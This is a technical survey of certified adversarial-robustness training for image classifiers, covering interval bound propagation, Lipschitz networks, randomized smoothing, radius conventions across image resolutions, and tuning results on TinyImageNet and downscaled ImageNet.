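# Scaling certified training to large models and datasets

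## What certified training proves and how it is done

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, nearly always image classifiers, so that a computer can later prove that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. The problem it addresses came to light around 2013, when researchers found that a classifier with excellent accuracy on ordinary photographs can switch to a wrong answer when someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one branch of the field, that these perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a good score on ordinary test images does not show whether a classifier is vulnerable to them.

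A guarantee against small changes covers every change up to a set size, called the radius and written ε. Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest amount by which any single colour value moves. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets every colour value move by up to two steps at once. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, so it limits the combined change across the whole image. With an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can move one colour value by 36 steps, or move all 3,072 colour values of a 32×32 image by about 0.65 of a step each.

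### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

The natural way to test a classifier is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss, moving the image back inside the radius whenever it leaves. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, combines several strong attacks. Adversarial training fits the network to images attacked during training, and the resulting networks resist further attacks well.

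Withstanding an attack does not prove that a network is robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a seemingly robust classifier of handwritten digits. They took an image of an eight, allowed changes of up to 0.1, and ran 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The network classified even the worst resulting image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found another image within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

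A certificate is a proof that no input change within a stated radius alters the network's prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. It proves only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that if the network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A network that outputs "dog" for every image can be certified on all of them at any radius, so the headline figure counts only certified images that the network also classifies correctly.

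Four accuracy figures matter from here on:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical robustness is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks at the chosen radius.
- True robust accuracy is the share that no change within the radius could spoil. Everyone would like to know it and almost nobody can compute it, because for standard networks the exact question is NP-complete.
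- Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which someone has a proof of stability at the stated radius. Papers also call it CRA, VRA or verified accuracy.

Researchers can't measure true robust accuracy, but they can bound it by measuring certified accuracy, which is never higher, and empirical robustness, which is never lower.

For a network trained on attacks, the bracket between certified accuracy and empirical robustness is usually too wide to be useful. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that reruns the main training methods under equal conditions, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a classifier on PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, using the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. It reached 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% empirical robustness, but its certified accuracy was about zero. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verification program certified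 none of the first ten test images. The program's failure to find proofs is not evidence that the network errs on those images.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran the same kind of check on 500 images per dataset, with less uniform results. On a shrunken version of the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, an attack-trained network had 25.34% empirical robustness, but the verifier certified none of the images. On the 200-class TinyImageNet, the verifier certified 17.4% of the images for such a network. De Palma trained that network with a heavier penalty on the size of its weights, which may partly explain the difference.

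### Passing intervals through the network

Certified training shapes the network so that the proof becomes easy. The commonest method against ℓ∞ changes is interval bound propagation (IBP). Instead of one number for each unit in the network, the computer carries a lower and an upper limit from layer to layer. At the input, a pixel value x lies between x − ε and x + ε. Write every interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns them into

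μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The signs go because, in the worst case, each input moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest. After the linear layer usually comes a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the lower limit μ′ − r′ and the upper limit μ′ + r′ gives the correct new limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

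In a layer with two units, unit A computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and unit B computes x₁ − x₂. At the inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, A is 0.4 and B is 0.1. Each input may move up or down by at most 0.1. All the weights are 1 or −1, so each output can move by at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and B between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU then trims B's range to between 0 and 0.3.

Suppose the two outputs are the scores of two classes, A and B, and A is correct. On the unchanged input, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.1. The intervals allow A to fall to 0.2 and B to rise to 0.3, so IBP cannot certify the prediction. But no single input produces both of those scores, because A reaches its minimum only when x₁ is low and B reaches its maximum only when x₁ is high. A's true worst-case lead is 0.1, so the prediction is stable even though IBP cannot prove it. With the radius halved to 0.05,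 A stays above 0.3 and B below 0.2, so IBP can certify the prediction.

To train with these limits, Gowal and colleagues set the correct class's score to its lower limit and every other score to its upper limit, then compute the usual cross-entropy loss on these worst-case outputs. In the example at radius 0.1, the ordinary loss is 0.554 and the worst-case loss, which gradient descent minimises, is 0.744. This kind of loss is called a bound-based loss. If the worst-case outputs favour the correct class, the image is certified with no further work. Gowal and colleagues mix this loss with the ordinary loss and raise the radius slowly from zero during training, a schedule they found necessary.

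Such crude limits are often too loose to be useful on an arbitrary network, especially a deep one, but training can tighten them. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the interval limits alone gave Gowal and colleagues' network a certified accuracy of 31.56%. A solver that needs far more computation raised the figure only to 32.04%, so the interval calculation was nearly exact for the weights found in training. Restricting the weights in this way lowers clean accuracy.

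### Bounding the slope

Deterministic certified training against ℓ2 changes mostly works by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and that of a ReLU is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on L for the whole network.

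With that limit in hand, the certificate needs one more number: the margin, meaning the score of the top class minus the score of the runner-up. An input change of length d moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L·d. The quickest way to close the gap between two scores is to lower one and raise the other by equal amounts, and a move of length L·d then closes the gap by √2·L·d. The prediction is therefore safe against every change shorter than

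margin / (√2·L).

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and L is 1. The certified radius is then 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. This image passes at 36/255, or 0.141, a radius at which papers on Lipschitz methods commonly report certified accuracy. It fails at a radius of 1, which is customary in work on randomized smoothing (described below) and would require a margin of 1.414. As with the intervals, failing means that the calculation gives no proof, so a harmful change may or may not exist.

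A large margin does not by itself guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 5, but it also raises L to 10, so the radius stays the same. Overestimating L also shrinks the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, computed an upper limit on L for an ordinarily trained network and found it about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could locate. With L = 40 in the example above, the certified radius falls from 0.354 to 0.009, enough to cover a two-step change in one colour value.

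Training has to keep the Lipschitz constant L small and known while widening the margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues do both through the loss. Before computing it, they add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they want to certify. For c = 36/255 and L = 1, this adds about 0.2, so the correct class must lead by more than that to keep the highest score. The method closely resembles the use of worst-case outputs in IBP. It can also trade accuracy for robustness, since Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is extremely large, the best available function is a constant one.

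Many later designs bound L through the architecture. A 1-Lipschitz network is built only from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so L is at most 1 whatever weights training produces. The preferred building block is the orthogonal layer, a linear layer that preserves lengths exactly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) call orthogonal matrices fundamental to these networks because they keep the product of the layers' constants close to the network's true constant. Checking an image then takes a single pass through the network to get the margin, followed by a division.

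### Between attacks and bounds

IBP overstates the danger to an image, as units A and B showed, while an attack can only understate it. An expressive loss has a dial, α, that moves continuously from one to the other. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, coined the term, and one of their examples, MTL-IBP, is just a weighted average:

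loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image) + α × (loss on the IBP worst-case outputs).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure IBP training. The best setting depends heavily on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. A very small weight on the bound is enough at the smaller radius because the network is checked after training with a stronger method, a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits a question that simple bounds leave open into easier cases.

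Mao and colleagues measured what this buys on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with one architecture throughout:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Empirical robustness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – |
| PGD attacks | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The IBP network's accuracy under attack is only 0.11 points above its certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within that margin. The gap is wider for MTL-IBP, at 3.28 points, but MTL-IBP does better in every column. Its clean accuracy is still over 12 points lower than with ordinary training, even on a dataset with ten classes and a radius of two colour steps.

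### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any network, which is why it reached full-size ImageNet early, but its guarantees are probabilistic. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes the majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that if the winning class has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, the vote is stable within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. In practice p is not known exactly. As Sun, Mao and Vechev explain in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), a finite number of noisy samples gives a lower limit on p that holds with a chosen probability, so the guarantee holds with that probability too. Hu and colleagues,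 who work on the competing Lipschitz approach, report that the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1% and that smoothing requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image. The rest of this account covers deterministic certificates, with smoothing as a point of comparison.

### The datasets

Five datasets carry most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images |
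|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Downscaled ImageNet (ImageNet64) | 64×64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 |
| ImageNet | varies, usually cropped to 224×224 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 |

Downscaled ImageNet contains the same photographs as ImageNet at a lower resolution. Of the five datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have the fewest training images per class, with 500 each, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and roughly 1,300 in ImageNet.

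### Seven layers

Certified accuracy falls steeply on larger datasets. De Palma and colleagues trained networks with CC-IBP, an expressive loss closely related to MTL-IBP, and certified 63.51% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2/255. At 1/255, they certified 26.45% on TinyImageNet and 13.56% on downscaled ImageNet. Empirical robustness to attacks has scaled much better. They reported that by 2023 an attack-trained network had reached 57.70% empirical robustness on ImageNet at 4/255, four times the radius used for downscaled ImageNet.

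The standard remedy for a hard dataset elsewhere in deep learning is a bigger network and more data. Researchers have begun to apply it to ℓ2 certificates, where the largest 1-Lipschitz networks now have one to two billion parameters, but mostly not to ℓ∞ certificates. Deeper networks loosen the interval bounds, and the worst-case running time of an exact verifier grows exponentially with network size. The standard architecture in ℓ∞ work is CNN-7, a plain convolutional network with seven layers, compared with sixteen in VGG16, a standard image classifier from 2014. De Palma used CNN-7 in 2026 for all three datasets, widening one layer near the end to handle the thousand classes of downscaled ImageNet.

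## Choosing the norm, the radius and the image resolution

Researchers report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for both CIFAR-10 and full-size ImageNet. This requirement is much milder on ImageNet, because a 224×224 image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image and the radius limits the combined change to all of them.

### One radius at three resolutions

If an attacker moves each of n colour values by t, the change has an ℓ2 length of t√n. The table uses this rule to convert t to ℓ2 length and back.

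| | 32×32 | 64×64 | 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 3,072 | 12,288 | 150,528 |
| Shift per value, ℓ2 radius 36/255 spread evenly | 0.65/255 | 0.32/255 | 0.09/255 |
| Shift per value, ℓ2 radius 1 spread evenly | 4.60/255 | 2.30/255 | 0.66/255 |
| ℓ2 length of a 1/255 shift in every value | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.52 |

An ordinary image file cannot store a shift of 0.09 steps, so it helps to count whole steps too. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 36/255 can move 36² = 1,296 colour values by one step each. That is 42% of the values in a 32×32 image but only 0.9% of those in a 224×224 image. At radius 1, the attacker can move 65,025 values by one step each, or 43% of the values in the larger image. Per colour value, radius 1 on full-size ImageNet is therefore about as strict as 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

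The same rule converts certificates between norms. An ℓ2 certificate at radius r covers every ℓ∞ change up to r/√n. At 224×224, a certificate at radius 1 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes up to 0.66/255, and covering 1/255 would take a radius of 1.52. In the other direction, no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so an ℓ∞ certificate at ε covers ℓ2 changes up to ε and generally no further. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255, a large radius in ℓ∞ work, therefore generally covers less than a quarter of an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

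On 32×32 images, an ℓ2 certificate at radius 108/255 also covers ℓ∞ changes up to 1.95/255, just short of the 2/255 common in ℓ∞ work. *LipNeXt* compares Lipschitz networks trained without generated data and lists a best CIFAR-10 certified accuracy of 49.0% at 108/255. MTL-IBP, which trains on interval bounds, reached 64.41% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. This suggests that training for ℓ∞ directly is the better choice when the concern is small changes everywhere in the image. MTL-IBP isn't necessarily better overall, because the ℓ2 certificates also cover larger changes concentrated in a few pixels.

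Lipschitz certificates also exist for ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues give a formula for any ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, the certified radius is margin/(2L), because one score can fall by L·ε while another rises by L·ε. But L must now bound how much the network stretches ℓ∞ distances, and an orthogonal layer with m inputs can stretch them by a factor of up to √m.

### Enlarging an image without adding detail

If we enlarge two images by replacing each pixel with a k×k block of copies, the ℓ2 distance between them grows by a factor of k, because every squared difference now occurs k² times. The ℓ∞ distance does not change, because the largest single difference stays the same.

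Certificates scale in the same way. Suppose a classifier for large images averages each k×k block and passes the result to a classifier for small images. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so averaging divides the ℓ2 length of any change by at least k, and it never increases the ℓ∞ size. If the small classifier has an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 on the averaged 32×32 image, the combined classifier has one at 252/255, or 0.99, on the 224×224 original. An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 stays at 2/255.

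A classifier can average any photograph down to a lower resolution, although this loses fine detail. A fixed ℓ2 radius therefore becomes easier to certify as resolution rises. A fixed ℓ∞ radius need not become harder, since the classifier can ignore the extra detail. If ℓ∞ methods do worse on larger versions of the same images, the cause is the bounds and the training.

It is less clear how much a certified classifier could gain from the extra detail. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variance, but a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy. When they kept only components 1–16 and 513–3072, a standard network reached 86%, but robust test accuracy was only 35%. The low-variance components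 carry plenty of information about the class, but a small perturbation can overwrite it. The same is probably true of fine detail in larger photographs, though this experiment did not vary the image size.

### Input dimension in theory and experiment

Some theorists have argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine one such theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues. It fixes the mean squared error γ = ε²/n, and assumes that the probability density of each class never exceeds some number U. For any classifier that gives the class less than half of the input space, the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example is then at least

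1 − U·e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

This approaches 1 as n grows if U stays fixed, but U may change with n. Images enlarged by copying pixels occupy no volume in the larger space, so no finite U exists for them. For real photographs, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies at sizes from 32×32 to 96×96, and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of colour values. With their estimates, the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative.

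Prach and Lampert's own theorem shows that more training data may not be enough. For any number of training examples N, they construct classification problems with ⌈log₂N⌉ + 7 dimensions on which every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy. Yet each problem has a perfectly robust classifier, and a linear classifier easily reaches 100% ordinary accuracy. For 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10, 23 dimensions are enough. The label is an arbitrary function of 22 coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the 23rd coordinate repeats the label at a tiny magnitude. An ordinary classifier can rely on the tiny coordinate, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn a table of 2²² (4.2 million) arbitrary entries from 50,000 examples. This is a worst case, because image labels are far from arbitrary. In other theorems, the necessary number of parameters also grows with dimension.

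Few experiments vary only the resolution. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet does not isolate its effect, because the classes and the number of images differ too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three sets of large images, of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures, and shrank each to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400. They trained separate networks at every size, with four architectures and four training or defence methods, and looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by mean squared error, with which PGD could fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This error fell as resolution rose. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, it dropped from 2.42×10⁻⁴ at 64×64 to 4.32×10⁻⁵ at 400×400.

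They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct in higher dimensions. This is true per colour value, where the root-mean-square shift fell from 4.0 steps to 1.7. But the ℓ2 length of the change rose from 1.7 to 4.6, so the same network became harder to fool within a fixed ℓ2 radius. Copying pixels would have multiplied the length by 6.25, to 10.8, so the network got only part of the possible benefit. These results are for attacks, and no comparable experiment seems to exist for certified training.

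### Why interval bounds suffer

Interval half-widths add up over all of a unit's inputs. A unit in a dense layer applied to the whole image sums 3,072 half-widths at 32×32 and 150,528 at 224×224.

If the larger image only repeats pixels, dividing every weight by k² restores both the old value and the old half-width, but training usually starts from random weights with a typical size of about 1/√m for m inputs. The unit's value then stays moderate because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The half-widths are never negative, so they add up to about 0.8√m·ε, which is 44ε at 32×32, 88ε at 64×64 and 310ε at 224×224. With ε = 1/255, the half-width at 224×224 is 1.2, while the unit's own value is typically below 1.

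Convolutions move the problem to later layers. A 3×3 convolution over three colours sums 27 inputs at every resolution, so the half-width starts at about 4ε. But the network still has to combine information from the whole image, through extra layers or a larger dense layer near the end. Doubling the image's height and width without changing the strides gives that dense layer four times as many inputs.

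Narrow layers can also widen the intervals. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) consider high-dimensional data that vary in only k independent directions. A linear layer with k units can store each data point, and a second layer can restore it exactly. For randomly chosen directions, though, interval propagation returns intervals about 0.64k times as wide as the originals, or 64 times for k = 100. Even the tightest possible intervals would be about 8 times as wide for k = 100. They find that avoiding any widening takes at least as many units as the data have dimensions, which is 150,528 for a 224×224 image. This result shows only how badly intervals handle compression, since a classifier does not have to restore its input.

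One architecture avoids the summing. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes units that output the ℓ∞ distance between the input and a stored vector, plus a bias. If every input moves by at most ε, the output also moves by at most ε, however many inputs there are. This distance is highly non-smooth, which makes training difficult, so researchers have replaced it with a smoother ℓp distance during training.

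### Memory and downsampling

A full-resolution feature map takes four times as much memory at 64×64 as at 32×32, and 49 times as much at 224×224. Some orthogonal convolutions need even more computation and memory because they work on the image's Fourier transform, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. Brau and colleagues explain that converting the result back into an ordinary kernel would make the kernel as large as the image, so each layer performs two Fourier transforms instead. Because there is one frequency per pixel, a layer with 64 channels has 4.2 million complex matrix entries at 32×32 and 206 million at 224×224, though symmetry roughly halves both numbers.

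Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that several networks with orthogonal convolutions do not easily fit in memory with 224×224 images, though they see no theoretical obstacle to training them. Their own network, LiResNet, shrinks the image in its first layer, with a stride of 2 for CIFAR, 4 for TinyImageNet and 14 for ImageNet. The rest of the network therefore works on 16×16 feature maps for every dataset. Each 14×14 patch of an ImageNet image contains 588 colour values, and the ImageNet model has 588 channels, so the first layer can shrink the image without discarding information.

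When a Lipschitz network shrinks a feature map by averaging k×k blocks, that layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1/k. If the certificate uses 1 instead, averaging reduces the margin without tightening the Lipschitz bound. Multiplying the averages by k brings the constant back to 1, but differences within a block are still lost. Prach and Lampert use PixelUnshuffle, which moves the pixels of each block into separate channels. This preserves the length of every vector but multiplies the number of channels by k².

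LipNeXt ends with ℓ2 pooling, which replaces each channel with the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose all 256 values in a 16×16 channel rise from 0.1 to 0.11, a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.16. Average pooling's output would increase by only 0.01, whereas ℓ2 pooling's would increase by the full 0.16.

### The customary radii

| Norm | Radius | Usual datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1/255 | TinyImageNet, downscaled ImageNet |
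| ℓ∞ | 2/255, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 |
| ℓ2 | 36/255 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ImageNet |
| ℓ2 | 72/255, 108/255 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
| ℓ2 | 1 | ImageNet |

The ℓ∞ radii are whole numbers of colour steps, starting from one. The ℓ2 radii 72/255 and 108/255 are two and three times 36/255. The only reason that Hu, Zou and colleagues, and also Prach and Lampert, give for using 36/255 is that it is common. The ImageNet experiments use the same radius as earlier work on smaller images, without adjusting it for resolution. Multiplying it by 7, in line with the pixel-copying argument, would give almost exactly 1, the radius that LipNeXt takes from randomized smoothing.

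The radius can change which method looks best. On CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, AOL, an older 1-Lipschitz design, reaches 49.0% certified accuracy, ahead of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at 43.3%. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads with 73.2% to AOL's 64.0%. Training also favours a particular range of radii. LiResNet's training radius rises from a tenth of the test radius to twice that radius. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues stop at 1.5 times the test radius, and they train separate ImageNet models for radii of 36/255 and 1.

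Comparing ImageNet results also requires knowing the input size and the scale of the pixel values. LiResNet uses 224×224 images. The *LipNeXt* paper does not state a size, but it probably also uses 224×224, because its network adapts LiResNet's overall layout. Neither paper states the pixel scaling, although a radius written as 36/255 implies values from 0 to 1. Prach and Lampert state that they subtract the average of each colour channel and do not rescale, which leaves distances unchanged. Many image classifiers also divide by the standard deviation, and dividing by 0.25, for example, makes every distance four times as large. A certified radius of 0.354 measured after that step corresponds to 0.089 on the original image.

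## Training with interval bounds on TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet

At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the best networks trained with interval bounds now certify about 31% of TinyImageNet test images and 14% of downscaled ImageNet. The first such network on downscaled ImageNet, in 2018, certified 6%. Most later networks use the same training procedure, and their results depend a good deal on its settings.

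### The procedure, and how each step fails

Training can go wrong at initialization. With ordinary random weights, the half-widths of the intervals grow at every layer, by a factor of about 19 in a 3×3 convolution over 64 channels. After a few such layers, the intervals are too wide to provide any information about the image. Recent papers therefore use an initialization that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021, which draws much smaller weights to prevent this growth.

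The warm-up comes next and usually lasts one epoch (one pass through the training images), with the ordinary loss on clean images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used an automatic search to choose from zero to five warm-up epochs. Their best TinyImageNet network used five.

The radius then rises from zero to its final value, usually exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. Gowal and colleagues warn that using interval bounds blindly gives unstable results. A run could fail, for example, because the worst-case loss is very high while the bounds are loose, and the network can lower it by giving every image the same scores, which shrinks the intervals to zero width. If those scores are also equal across classes, the loss is ln 200 = 5.3 on TinyImageNet and ln 1000 = 6.9 on downscaled ImageNet.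 In a collapsed run, the loss would therefore stay near that value, and clean and certified accuracy would both be 0.5% on TinyImageNet or 0.1% on downscaled ImageNet.

During the ramp-up, most papers add a penalty, also from Shi and colleagues, that fades as the radius approaches its final value. One part of the penalty discourages the intervals from widening as they pass through the network. The other balances the number of units that are on and off. Switching units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds, because a unit that is off for every allowed input has an interval of zero width, but such a unit carries no information about the image. Mao and colleagues found in *CTBENCH* that certified networks have sparser activations, meaning more of their units output zero.

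Batch normalization, which rescales each unit by averages over a batch of images, also helps keep this balance. Papers differ on whether to take the averages from clean or attacked images, and Kaulen and colleagues think it is unclear whether the choice matters.

An expressive loss also requires choosing the mixing weight α. On these datasets, good values are between 0.001 and 0.005. Weights this small still have an effect because cross-entropy grows roughly linearly with the wrong class's lead. If loose bounds let a wrong class lead by 500, the bound-based loss is about 500, and a weight of 0.001 reduces that to 0.5, which is still significant next to an attack loss of a few units.

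Setting α too low produces a network that resists attacks but whose robustness can't be verified. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried eight values between 0.05 and 0.0005 on TinyImageNet in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. As α fell, clean accuracy and empirical robustness rose, while certified accuracy rose for a while and then dropped sharply. A widening gap between empirical robustness and certified accuracy is therefore a sign that α is too low, which clean accuracy alone would not reveal.

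An ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, affects the bounds more directly, because the same absolute values determine the half-widths of the intervals. If the penalty is too strong, the network has too little freedom to fit the data.

In the last step, verification, De Palma starts with interval bounds and then tries CROWN, which bounds each unit between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers, and so preserves some information about which units depend on the same pixels. A PGD attack rules out images for which it finds an adversarial example. Branch-and-bound runs for up to 600 seconds on each remaining image, and any image still undecided at the time limit counts as a failure. On downscaled ImageNet, the correct class has to score higher than 999 others, so De Palma first removes the classes that the faster bounds have ruled out.

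The table gives the settings for two of De Palma's networks and for the TinyImageNet network with the highest certified accuracy in Kaulen and colleagues' search. CC-IBP mixes the attacked and worst-case scores before computing the loss, whereas MTL-IBP mixes the two losses.

| | CC-IBP, TinyImageNet | CC-IBP, downscaled ImageNet | MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 160 | 80 | 160 |
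| Warm-up epochs | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ramp-up epochs | 80 | 20 | 87 |
| Final training radius | 1/255 | 1/255 | 1.3/255 |
| PGD steps in training | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| α | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| ℓ1 weight | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 0.7×10⁻⁵ |
| Time limit per image | 600 s | 600 s | 1,000 s |
| Clean accuracy | 41.31% | 26.41% | 39.75% |
| Certified accuracy | 26.45% | 13.56% | 30.67% |

Most of the shortfall in certified accuracy for De Palma's networks comes from training, so a better verifier would not help much. Their empirical robustness is 30.00% on TinyImageNet and 16.75% on downscaled ImageNet, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 3.6 and 3.2 points of certified accuracy, respectively.

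### Downscaled ImageNet since 2018

Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-10-10, a residual network with 8 million parameters, on all 1,000 classes. It classified 15.96% of clean images correctly and certified 6.13%, well above the 0.1% that a constant classifier would have certified. They used only interval bounds for certification because an exact solver was too slow for a network of this size. Clean accuracy was much lower than the 51.16% they reached with ordinary training and the 48.48% they reached with adversarial training.

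Two years later, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, trained with linear bounds like those CROWN computes. Their software derives these bounds automatically for any architecture, including DenseNet and ResNeXt, whose layers connect in more complicated ways than a plain stack. Training with linear bounds had required too much computation on TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet because these datasets have so many classes. A shortcut that Xu and colleagues call loss fusion made it practical to use CROWN-IBP, a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines linear and interval bounds. This raised certified accuracy on downscaled ImageNet to 8.73%, with hardly any change in clean accuracy.

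The next gains came from using attacks in the loss when training the plain seven-layer CNN-7. SABR (Müller et al., 2023) runs a PGD attack, draws a box of half-width τε around the attacked image, with τ well below 1, and passes only that box through the network. TAPS, from the same year, splits the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part and then searches for an attack inside the resulting box, so that an underestimate in the second part offsets some of the overestimate from the first. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's smaller box. None of these losses is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is acceptable because the guarantee comes from verification after training.

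| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| 2023 | SABR | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| 2023 | Exp-IBP | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, re-run | 26.41% | 13.56% |

Exp-IBP is another expressive loss from De Palma and colleagues' 2023 paper. The last row gives De Palma's average over six training runs with α lowered from 0.05, the value in the 2023 paper, to 0.005. Its clean accuracy is 3.7 points higher than Exp-IBP's, but its certified accuracy is only 0.3 points higher. SortNet, an architecture that never increases ℓ∞ distances, beats all the interval methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, but its certified accuracy here is only 9.54%.

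### How much came from tuning

The evidence on this question is better for TinyImageNet, because two groups have re-tuned the same methods on it. Mao and colleagues used a grid search for *CTBENCH*. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 300 training runs per method and used Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next settings to try using a statistical model of the results so far. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first column gives figures from earlier papers, as listed by Kaulen and colleagues.

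| Method | Earlier figures | *CTBENCH* | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| STAPS | – | 30.63% / 22.31% | – |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Certified accuracy rose by 12.8 points from the earlier IBP figure to the best MTL-IBP figure, and roughly two thirds of that gain came from changing the loss. Changing the loss accounts for 9.1 points if we tune IBP first and 8.2 if we change the loss first, with tuning accounting for the remaining 3.7 or 4.6 points.

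Mao and colleagues concluded from all their benchmarks that the advantage of recent methods drops significantly once the older ones are compared fairly. This doesn't hold for certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's lead over IBP was 8.2 points in the earlier papers, 7.9 in *CTBENCH* and 9.1 in the 2026 search. The lead in clean accuracy did shrink, from 11.6 points to 7.6.

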